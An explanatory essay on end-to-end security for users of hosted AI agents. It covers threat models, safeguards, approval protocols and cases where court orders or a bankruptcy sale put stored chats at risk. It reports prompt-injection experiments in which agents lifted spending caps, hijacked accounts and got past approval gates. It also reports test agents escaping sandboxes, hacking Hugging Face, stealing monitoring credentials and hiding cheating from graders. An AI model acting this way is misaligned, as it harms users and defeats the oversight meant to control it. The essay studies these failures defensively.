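# End-to-end security for users of AI agents when the platform and the agents are compromised

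## What does end-to-end security mean when the endpoint is a person?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a person by calling software tools in a loop. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, then choose and take the next step. People give personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots access to their email, payment methods and browser sessions (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026, *I-HITL*). The agent often runs on a company's computers, where its user can't see what it does. End-to-end security for users of AI agents is about the protections that still hold when the agent or the computers it runs on work against the user.

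A user might have a hosted agent that reads her mail and pays her bills from her bank account, up to $200 a month. The *user* is the person the agent acts for and whose interests need protecting. The *agent* is the model together with its tools, its memory and the credentials that let it open her mailbox and authorise payments. The *platform* is the machines and software that run the agent, plus the company that operates them. If she installed the agent at home, her computer would be the platform. *Services*, such as her bank and mail provider, carry out the agent's requests. An agent or platform is *compromised* when it acts against her, whether the cause is manipulated input, a break-in, the model's own misbehaviour or a decision by the operator.

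When a user asks an agent to pay her electricity bill, her request passes through the platform and the agent before it reaches the bank, and the bank's confirmation of payment returns the same way. An *end-to-end guarantee* is a protection that the two ends establish and check themselves, so it does not depend on anything in between. Network engineers worked out the reasoning behind such guarantees decades before AI agents existed.

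### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1981 conference paper published in a journal in 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked where in a computer system a given function belongs. Their main example is a program that must move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damaging it. The program reads the file from A's disk and hands it to the communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where communication software unpacks them and passes the contents to the part of the program running on B, which writes them to disk.

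Every stage can fail. A's disk may return wrong data, or the software on either machine may copy the data incorrectly. A processor or memory chip may have a momentary fault. The network may lose packets, alter them or deliver them twice, and either computer may crash during the transfer.

One remedy is to reinforce each stage with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries. Saltzer and colleagues thought this wasteful and partly beyond the programmer's control, since every program in the chain must be correct and other people wrote some of them. They preferred "end-to-end check and retry". A stores the file with a checksum, a short number that would almost certainly change if the file did. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. The transfer is complete if the two numbers agree, and the program starts again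 if they differ.

Making the network perfectly reliable would remove only one of the five threats. The program would still need its checksum for the other four, and that checksum would catch the network's errors anyway.

A fault at MIT had shown what happens without such a check. A network there verified every packet on each hop between gateway computers, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and the checks on the hops could not catch errors introduced there. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

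Safeguards between the endpoints can still improve performance. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, and the losses are independent, a file of *n* packets arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% for 100 packets and under 1% for 500, so a program that could only resend whole files would need about 150 attempts on average for the larger one. A modest retry mechanism inside the network fixes this. It need not be perfect, because the endpoint catches any remaining losses, so how reliable to make it is an engineering trade-off.

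The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, returned a notice for each message it delivered, but these notices were of little use to applications. A sender wants to know whether the program at the far end acted on the message, and only that program can confirm that.

### Encrypted messaging

Saltzer and colleagues also applied the argument to secrecy. If the network encrypts the data, its users must trust it with the keys, the data is readable between the network's edge and the application, and the application still has to check who sent the message. Encrypting at the ends deals with all three problems.

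Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption. Messages travel through the company's servers, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains, but the sender's device scrambles the text and only the recipient's device holds the secret key that unscrambles it. A thief who breaks into the servers, a curious employee, or a government that demands the company's copy gets nothing readable. An outsider should not even be able to find out whether a message contains a particular word.

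*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025), which describes a standard for encrypted group messaging, uses "end-to-end" to mean that users keep some security "even in the face of malicious actions by the operator". A malicious delivery service, the part that stores and forwards messages, cannot add itself to a group or recover the group's key. It may be able to work out who belongs to the group, and it can block changes to the membership. Users must trust the authentication service far more, because it confirms which key belongs to which user, and anyone who takes it over can impersonate members. Some messaging apps avoid a central authority for this by having users compare keys themselves.

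Users also depend on the app being honest, though they seldom notice this. The company that runs the servers usually writes the app too, and a dishonest app could send the company a readable copy of everything. Knodel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a company that has promised not to read messages has a reputation to lose, and that experts examine popular apps closely enough to make cheating risky. The guarantee therefore still depends partly on trust in the company, though it requires much less trust than plain messaging does.

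### What an agent changes

A messaging company can do its whole job without reading a message. The bill-paying agent cannot. A model that receives scrambled text can do nothing useful with it, so somebody's device has to hand over the readable version, and encryption does not prevent that. No technique lets a person read a message and also stops her from showing it to others. The electricity company's bill may travel to her under perfect encryption and still end up in full on the platform's machines. (Hardware-isolated areas of a processor, called trusted execution environments, can in principle keep the operator out while the agent works.)

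*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an end be a user, a device located with the user or a set of devices under the user's control. It rules out access by any third-party endpoint, even one that operates under the user's identity. A hosted agent looks very much like a third-party endpoint, so it is probably not one of the user's ends.

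The agent also acts, and because it holds credentials, a payment request that it sends on a thief's behalf looks to the bank just like one that the user wanted. It also reports back to the user, who may not be able to tell when a report is false. *The end-to-end argument and application design*, which Clark, of the original trio, wrote with Blumenthal in 2011, argues that the ultimate endpoints are people and that computers are only their agents. In its example, a woman in St. Louis wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She asks San Francisco for the file's checksum, orders the transfer, asks Boston for the checksum of what arrived, and compares the two. This procedure catches accidental corruption, but it may not catch a computer that deliberately corrupts the file and sends her the checksum of the correct version.

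The user of the bill-paying agent is in the same position. When the agent says it has paid the electricity company $64, that report is like a checksum from the party she needs to check. A statement from the bank would be an end-to-end check if the platform could not alter it on its way to her.

Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". Under their proposal, a function belongs wherever it can be trusted to do its job, and the people at the ends decide where that is. Delegation is then acceptable, because a user who picks a mail server or spam filter she trusts has in effect extended her own end to include it. This raises a fair objection to treating the agent's platform as hostile, since the user chose the platform and it could count as part of her end too.

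The trouble is that her choice was made once, and the agent goes on reading mail from strangers. Any of those messages may turn it, in the middle of a task, without her having decided anything. Clark and Blumenthal saw a similar problem in the infected home computer, which they considered a deeper threat to the end-to-end argument than any server in the middle. Moving the work to a better-run server helps only if a trustworthy path runs all the way to the human, so that what appears on her screen is what the service put there. (This is the purpose of a trusted device, which the agent can neither control nor imitate.)

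The design depends on what counts as the endpoint. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies the original end-to-end argument to AI agents and treats the agent as the endpoint. An agent that outsiders can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so the paper puts the controls in a separate program beside each agent. This program, which security engineers call a *reference monitor*, checks every message and request against a policy that the agent cannot change. This is a sound remedy against a manipulated agent. If the user is the endpoint, however, the monitor is another intermediary, and an operator who runs both the monitor and its policy can rewrite the policy. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) places the endpoint beyond the agent, at the application and its human owners. The layer between agents can screen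 them and track their reputations, but it cannot ensure that an answer is correct, because only the application and its owners have the ground truth.

One way to compare designs is by their *trusted computing base*, the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the careful file transfer, it includes the programs at both ends but not the network. If nothing outside the platform checks the bill-paying agent's work, the agent's trusted computing base includes the model, the platform's software and the staff who can change either. The model is the hardest of these to rely on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%.

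The analogy with file transfer weakens here because attackers, unlike network errors, look for gaps in the checks. A failed transfer can also be retried, but a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover. The endpoint therefore has to approve irreversible actions before they take effect.

### Three cases of compromise

**A hijacked agent on a sound platform.** The usual cause is *prompt injection*, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Breckenridge and colleagues gave an agent access to a mailbox and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a $10 spending cap, and asked it only to summarise the mail. Without any break-in, emails from a simulated attacker led the agent to remove the cap, using a one-time code that the wallet company had sent to the same mailbox. In one full run, the agent then transferred $1,000 to the attacker.

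Telling an agent to ignore instructions in what it reads is not a simple fix, because useful work often depends on them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that has to summarise a software issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. A bill is a request for money from a stranger. An email announcing that the electricity company has changed its account number may be routine or fraudulent, and the agent has to decide how to handle it.

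**Someone else may have taken over the platform.** The intruder may be an outsider or one of the platform's own agents. Either way, the model's resistance to planted text no longer matters much, since whoever controls the machine can read the mail, use the credentials, edit the logs and change what the user sees. Breckenridge and colleagues assume an agent in full control of the platform. They concede that this is a strong assumption and that their own attacks did not need it, but defend it by citing agents that have escaped their confinement through configuration mistakes. They also cite early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of which used a file-editing tool to feed commands to the system and so gained the ability to run any code. An honest operator is at least on the user's side, and once it notices the intrusion, it can shut the intruder out and warn her.

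**A hostile operator** does not need to break in, because it already writes the software, chooses the model and keeps the logs. It can cheat one user while treating the rest well. The user cannot rely on its warnings or updates, because it could use those against her too. An operator can be hostile without being criminal, for example by steering her towards an electricity supplier that pays it a commission. Clark and Blumenthal separate reliability from trust because a component can work flawlessly and still serve interests other than the user's. They expect competition to keep most providers honest where users can leave. Competition is a weaker restraint when users are locked in or cannot see what the provider is doing.

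A defence against a hostile operator does not cover all the milder cases. Hardware that hides the user's mail from the operator does not stop a hijacked agent running inside that hardware from forwarding the mail to a stranger. A checkpoint that stops the hijacked agent may give no protection against the operator who runs the checkpoint.

### Four things to protect

The user has four things at stake, and a design can protect one while leaving another open.

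*Secrecy of data* covers her whole mailbox, not just her bills, because the agent can read all of it, and a leak cannot be undone. *Authority over actions* means that nothing happens in her name without her permission. The two are hard to separate because access to data can allow actions she never authorized. In another experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues, an agent with no shopping credentials used its email access to reset the user's Amazon password, then bought a $500 camera for the attacker. The $200 limit only partly protects her authority. If it holds, it caps her monthly loss, but it still allows a $180 payment to a thief.

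*Truth of reports* is her ability to find out what the agent did and what it left undone. A false report also prolongs other harms. For example, if the agent pays a thief and records the payment as the electricity bill, she may not look into it until the supplier sends a reminder.

*The power to stop the agent* depends on who has to carry out the order. A stop button on the platform's website relies on the platform, which, if compromised, can show "stopped" and let the agent continue. An order to the bank to refuse the agent's payments does not need the platform's cooperation, as long as the user can give it without going through the platform. Stopping the agent is also easier to secure than ensuring that it does something. No check at the endpoints can force a compromised platform to pay the electricity bill on time, just as encryption cannot make a malicious delivery service deliver messages.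 At most, the user can hope to learn of the failure soon enough to pay the bill herself.

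## How far can a platform's own safeguards be trusted?

A company that runs agents usually also supplies the protections against them. The bill-paying agent might come with a model trained to distrust suspicious requests, a filter that scans incoming mail, a sandbox around the programs it runs, a prompt that asks the user to confirm large payments, and a privacy policy. These safeguards stop many attacks, but each depends on something else working correctly, usually something on the platform that the user cannot inspect.

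### What each safeguard depends on

Developers train models to resist manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes training models to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's instructions prevail over a stranger's. This protects the user only if the model behaves on new inputs as it did in its developer's tests and the platform runs the model it advertises, and she can't see whether either is true. Behaviour can also get worse between versions. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If a platform switches models, its users get the new model's behaviour without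 choosing it.

Filters and monitors check the model from outside. A filter might be a small AI model that scores each email for signs of prompt injection, while a monitor might check the agent's reasoning and requests as it works. The Frontier Model Forum calls these controls probabilistic because they lower an attacker's chance of success without eliminating it. They can detect an attack only if the evidence is in the material they check, and a bill with a thief's account number may look normal. Planted text can also enter the agent's stored memory and reappear weeks later in another task. A monitor is useful only if the agent can't tamper with it and someone acts on its alarms.

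A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use, whatever planted text leads the model to attempt. This makes it a stronger safeguard than a filter, and the Forum's brief advises against relying on detection alone. But a sandbox works only if the software enforcing it has no exploitable flaw, staff have configured it correctly, and none of the services the agent is allowed to use offers a way around it.

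It also doesn't prevent harm that the agent's permissions allow. The brief repeats a rule of thumb among practitioners that an agent is most dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to send things out. Removing any one of the three prevents the typical theft but makes the agent somewhat less useful. The bill-paying agent needs all three to do its job.

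A permission prompt makes the agent wait until the user agrees. It works if the prompt reaches her, if it describes what will happen, if only she can answer it, and if she reads it. The Forum's brief raises the possibility that people who click through prompts create only an illusion of oversight. The agent may also bypass the prompt without her. Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten models released between April and July 2026 against approval gates in three settings. Injected text succeeded at least once against seven, five and seven of the ten models, respectively, but never against Anthropic's Claude models.

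Company promises cover decisions that the technical safeguards leave to the operator, such as whether to sell the user's data and when to delete it. These promises hold only while the company is willing to keep them, remains solvent, and is not under a court order to do otherwise.

Anyone who controls the platform can bypass all the technical safeguards, so these safeguards depend heavily on the platform's own security. In August 2026, a leading developer published a detailed account of how part of its own platform's security had failed.

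### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with stronger safeguards, played a smaller part.

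The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they inferred that the company might host the solutions to their test problems.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as a unit. They collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

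On 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's research systems. They gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The company had several chances to intervene earlier.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
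| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had held administrator control of an internal software service since late June | A further alert led responders to the break-in. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
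| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before either company had connected it to OpenAI's agents |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster | An alert came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

In June the monitoring tool alerted staff, who correctly identified the cause but judged it harmless. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, or why that mattered. After Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

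On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert and nearly three hours before responders began to stop the tests. An alarm like this would give a user useful evidence afterwards, but it would not have kept her passwords secret.

The report also suggests that training can make models less safe. OpenAI reviewed a training run used to produce the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed parts of its environment that were off limits. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because the agents that did it finished their tasks. Some models also tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by altering their outputs or message logs, but OpenAI found no case where they changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors.

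Difficult tasks made the problem worse. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A personal agent will also meet tasks it cannot finish as intended, for instance when a payment page fails to load. The incident suggests that persistence, which users want, can lead an agent to look for unauthorised ways to finish a task.

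OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It called for several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, and warned that models may attack the controls. It has since moved high-risk code into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

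The incident shows that a well-funded operator with a security team and full access to its own logs can misread an attack in progress. The user of a hosted agent has none of those resources and must rely on the operator's judgement. The incident took place in a research environment with important safeguards off, so it can't be used to estimate how often a consumer's agent would behave this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta each said, in the following weeks, that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

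### Why independence matters

The value of an extra safeguard depends heavily on whether it fails for the same reasons as the existing ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a filter misses 1% of fraudulent payment requests, and that a reviewer (a second AI model that checks the agent's actions) also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

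which is 0.01%, or one request in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the filter's failures also disable the reviewer. An intruder might have switched both off with the same stolen password, for example. In the other nine tenths, the reviewer still misses its usual 1%. The probability that both fail is then

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

or about 0.11%. A modest overlap has made joint failure eleven times as likely.

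Making the reviewer more accurate barely reduces the share of requests that both checks miss. If the reviewer missed 0.1% of requests instead of 1%, that share would fall from 0.109% to 0.101%, because even a more accurate reviewer catches nothing when it has been switched off. Halving the overlap between the two checks' failures to one in twenty would lower the share to about 0.06%. A platform in this position should therefore focus on separating the two checks.

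Small probabilities also add up when an attacker can keep trying. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% if the checks are independent and about 66% with the one-in-ten overlap.

Real platforms have many sources of overlap. OpenAI's agents read secrets that included the credentials for its monitoring sensors, and anyone who holds such credentials may be able to stop the monitor from detecting activity. Before July, many of the company's research workloads also shared a single credential for the internal software service that the agents compromised. Even without a break-in, wording that fools an agent may well fool its reviewer if both are copies of the same model.

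A hostile operator can defeat every check that runs on the platform, including a reference monitor, so adding more checks gives the user no further protection against that operator.

### How hard is it to break into the platform?

These calculations matter more because taking over a well-defended network no longer seems to require a rare team of experts. The AI Security Institute tested AI models on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range, without human help, in every run that finished.

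Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

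The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its research summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A customer who asked the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would face filters that the test left out, and the company's defenders might well notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

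They would also have to respond in time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took slightly longer than that to stop the first tests after the alert. The two networks differ too much for a strict comparison, but both cases suggest that a defence relying on people to notice and react has only hours to work.

A model that fails on the range may still be dangerous, because testing it alone can miss what it can do with help. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but agents running on it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, partly by reusing methods and credentials that agents running on the stronger model had found.

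The range result matters to users mostly because it suggests that breaking into a platform could become cheaper. Taking over a platform used to require skilled people working for weeks or months. With a model of this strength and no safeguards, an attempt might cost an attacker a few hundred dollars. It is therefore reasonable for users to plan for a break-in even if the platform's operator is honest and competent.

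### The case for the platform

OpenAI argues that the Hugging Face incident shows little about its products, because the agents ran without the protections that customers get. It has some evidence for this from a test it built after the incident, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and control software from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate in the simpler research set-up.

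OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system on records of the incident. This system has another model examine any action that needs elevated permissions before it takes effect, and then blocks the action or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

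A hundredfold reduction is large, and users would be worse off without it, but these are a company's findings about its own products, on an incident whose course it already knew. Auto-review was not in place at the time, so the agents in the records were not trying to get past it. The findings cover most of the dangerous actions, not all of them, and in June the company had an alert and did not act on it. The evidence supports the view that production safeguards make such incidents much rarer, but it does not show how they would hold up against an attacker who had studied them.

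Operators also see patterns that no user can. Suppose a thief poses as an electricity company and emails 50,000 people a false notice that its account number has changed. Each recipient sees only one slightly unusual email, but the operator can see the same account number appear in thousands of mailboxes within an hour and block it for everyone. An operator can also cancel stolen credentials and fix a flaw before most of its customers have heard of it.

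The investigation of the July incident worked in a similar way. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. This helped show that the two companies were investigating the same event, which the owner of a single account could not have worked out.

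An operator needs to see its users' mail to spot a pattern in it, so a platform that cannot read their data loses some of its ability to warn them. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the problems that still need research. A user who fears thieves more than she fears the operator may sensibly let the operator read her mail, but she cannot count on that arrangement if the operator itself becomes the threat.

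### Promises that change hands

A company that promises privacy may not always be the one holding the data. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, therapists and doctors, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Many users had told these chatbots things as private as anything in an inbox, even though the chatbots do not read email or pay bills.

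Those users had reason to expect privacy. The company stated in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When two consumer groups tested a bot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The bot could not guarantee this. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the written policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit the sale of at least some chats, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

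The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was set up in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. The contract depended on a court order that would move the chats without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Forty-two attorneys general objected that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts and that nothing in the deal obliged the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

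In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs, which won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, will keep the service running and maintain its privacy standards, and that users can keep their accounts and chat histories only if their information moves with the platform. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer.

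The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale. Users therefore have some legal protection, and the judge may add conditions. But other people will decide what happens to chats that users have already handed over, and the proposed new owner did not exist when users wrote them.

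A court can also override a company's promise while the company is healthy and wants to keep it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted to search its chat logs for evidence. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats, as well as outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's programming interface, which the company had previously kept for 30 days, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

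OpenAI called the order an overreach and asked the judge to reconsider. She declined because it was too early to weigh the burden against the value of the evidence, according to the law firm Duane Morris's commentary *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The two sides later agreed to end the obligation, and on 9 October 2025 the court approved ending it, effective from 26 September.

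That did not erase what OpenAI had already saved. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* lists exceptions for existing logs and for accounts the newspaper had flagged. Later that month, the newspaper was still demanding that OpenAI keep a specific set of data from April to September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

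In January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million of the logs to the newspaper and other publishers. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the judges considered privacy, relying on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use the material.

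These precautions reduce the harm, though a long conversation can identify a person even without her name. OpenAI broke its word because a court ordered it to preserve the chats, not for profit. It had objected in court and lost, and people who had deleted their chats could do nothing. OpenAI had conversations to preserve because, unlike an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, it held them in readable form.

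## What must lie outside the agent's reach for a user's approval to count?

A user usually approves an agent's actions through the platform, by clicking a button or typing a code. An agent that controls the platform can click the button itself. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out which communication links must be beyond the agent's control before a bank can be sure the user herself approved. They call a scheme that gives this assurance an *inalienable human-in-the-loop* (I-HITL) protocol, because the agent cannot take the user's approval away from her.

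### The parties and their channels

The model starts with a user, a platform and a service. The agent controls the platform completely. The service, here the user's bank, is honest and makes exactly the payments she approves. But the bank cannot see her, so it has to judge from the messages it receives whether she approved.

Each link between two parties is a one-way *channel*, with a label for what the agent can do to the messages on it.

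| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

On an authentic channel, everyone who handles a message can read it but nobody can change it, roughly like a postcard with an unforgeable signature. On a confidential channel, anyone can send a message but only the owner can read it, roughly like a letter dropped into a locked letterbox. The agent can delay or block messages on any channel, including a secure one.

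An approval protocol begins with enrolment, in which the bank obtains a *verification key*, a number it uses to check later approvals. When a payment needs approval, the bank sends out a request, such as "pay $80 to the electricity company", and should receive a proof if the user agrees. It then checks the proof against the request and the key.

The protocol has to meet two requirements. *Completeness* means that if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the user says yes, the bank ends up with a proof it accepts. *Approval-binding* means that the agent cannot produce an acceptable proof for any request unless the user saw that request and approved it. With *vk* for the verification key, *m* for the request and *π* for the proof, approval-binding is the condition

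Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1 ⟹ Approved(*m*) = 1.

A bank can easily satisfy approval-binding alone by refusing every payment, or completeness alone by accepting every payment. Approval-binding is demanding because it must hold even if the agent interferes with enrolment, runs many approvals at once, and persuades the user to agree to any number of other requests.

### Why approval through the platform alone fails

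Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no protocol can be both complete and approval-binding if every message between the user and the bank passes through the platform.

The proof relies on impersonation. Any protocol must tell the user what to do when she agrees to a request. The agent has these instructions too, so it can write a small program that follows them, in effect a copy of the user, and run it on the platform.

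1. During enrolment, the agent gives the copy every message meant for the user, and sends the copy's replies to the bank as if they were hers.
2. The agent asks the bank to pay $180 to a thief. The bank sends an approval request, which the agent again gives to the copy.
3. The agent tells the copy that the user agrees, and the copy sends whatever a consenting user would send.
4. The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received from a consenting user. Because the protocol is complete, the bank must accept them.

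The real user never saw the request, so the bank has accepted a payment she did not approve.

This argument holds for any number of messages and any cryptography, even if the user could encrypt messages in her head. A longer passcode or an extra confirmation screen therefore cannot fix the problem. The emailed passcodes that agents got past in Breckenridge and colleagues' tests had this weakness.

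The argument assumes that a program can imitate the user. A puzzle that only people could solve would defeat it. CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots, are based on this idea, but they are no longer a promising solution. Breckenridge and colleagues stopped, to comply with Amazon's terms, when a CAPTCHA appeared in 23 of their 500 attempts to take over an Amazon account, but they expected that the agent could have solved every one.

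The proof also assumes that the user and the bank share no secret at the start. If she knows something that the agent doesn't, the copy may not be able to imitate her.

### What a secret agreed beforehand changes

The impossibility argument goes back to research on online banking and internet voting. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, asked when a person can communicate securely with a distant server through a compromised computer. They represented the person, the computer, the server and a trusted device as points on a graph, and determined which links between them make this possible. If the person starts with no secret and has no link to the device, she cannot keep a message to the server secret or prove that it came from her.

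They also showed that, in theory, secrets agreed beforehand remove the need for a device. Suppose the bank and the user have agreed in person that the code 7KQ2 means "pay $80 to the electricity company". She types 7KQ2 into the platform, and the bank looks up its meaning. The agent doesn't know the code for any other payment, so the most it can do is block this payment.

Some voting systems use a secure route to send each voter a sheet with a different random code for each candidate. The voter types in the code for her choice. This is practical because the candidates are known in advance. A bank using this method would have to know every payee and amount before it issued the codes.

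Each code also works only once, because the agent sees it as the user types it. A password has the same weakness, since the agent learns it the first time the user enters it on the platform. Basin and colleagues considered protocols based on such shared secrets of marginal practical interest. They pointed out that people would normally read the codes from a sheet, which their model treats as a trusted device.

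A secret may last longer if the user never types it. Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues studied logins in which the user and the server share a secret but malware may be recording the user's keystrokes and screen. In one approach, she combines the secret with a fresh challenge in her head and types only the answer. For payments, she would have to do this for each one, and the answer would have to depend on the payee and the amount.

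If the approval code doesn't depend on the payment details, the agent can use it to approve a different payment. Suppose the bank gives the user a printed list of one-time codes, none of them tied to a particular payment. She types "pay $80 to the electricity company" and the next code on the list. The agent keeps the code, changes the order to "pay $180 to the thief" and sends both to the bank. The code is genuine and unused, so the bank pays. The agent can then show her a confirmation that the electricity company has received $80.

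Basin and colleagues proved that every device that gives out information but never receives any has this weakness. Such a device cannot protect a message the user has just composed, because its output doesn't depend on that message. The agent can replace the real payment with a false one in everything the user sends, and change it back in everything she sees.

The remedy is a code computed from the payment. In one of their protocols, the user types the payment into her computer, which passes it to a small device that shares a secret key with the bank. The device displays the payment and a code calculated from the payment and the key. If the details are right, she types the code into the computer, which sends both to the bank. The bank repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. If the computer changes the payment before it reaches the device, the user sees the wrong details on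 the display. If the computer changes it afterwards, the codes don't match.

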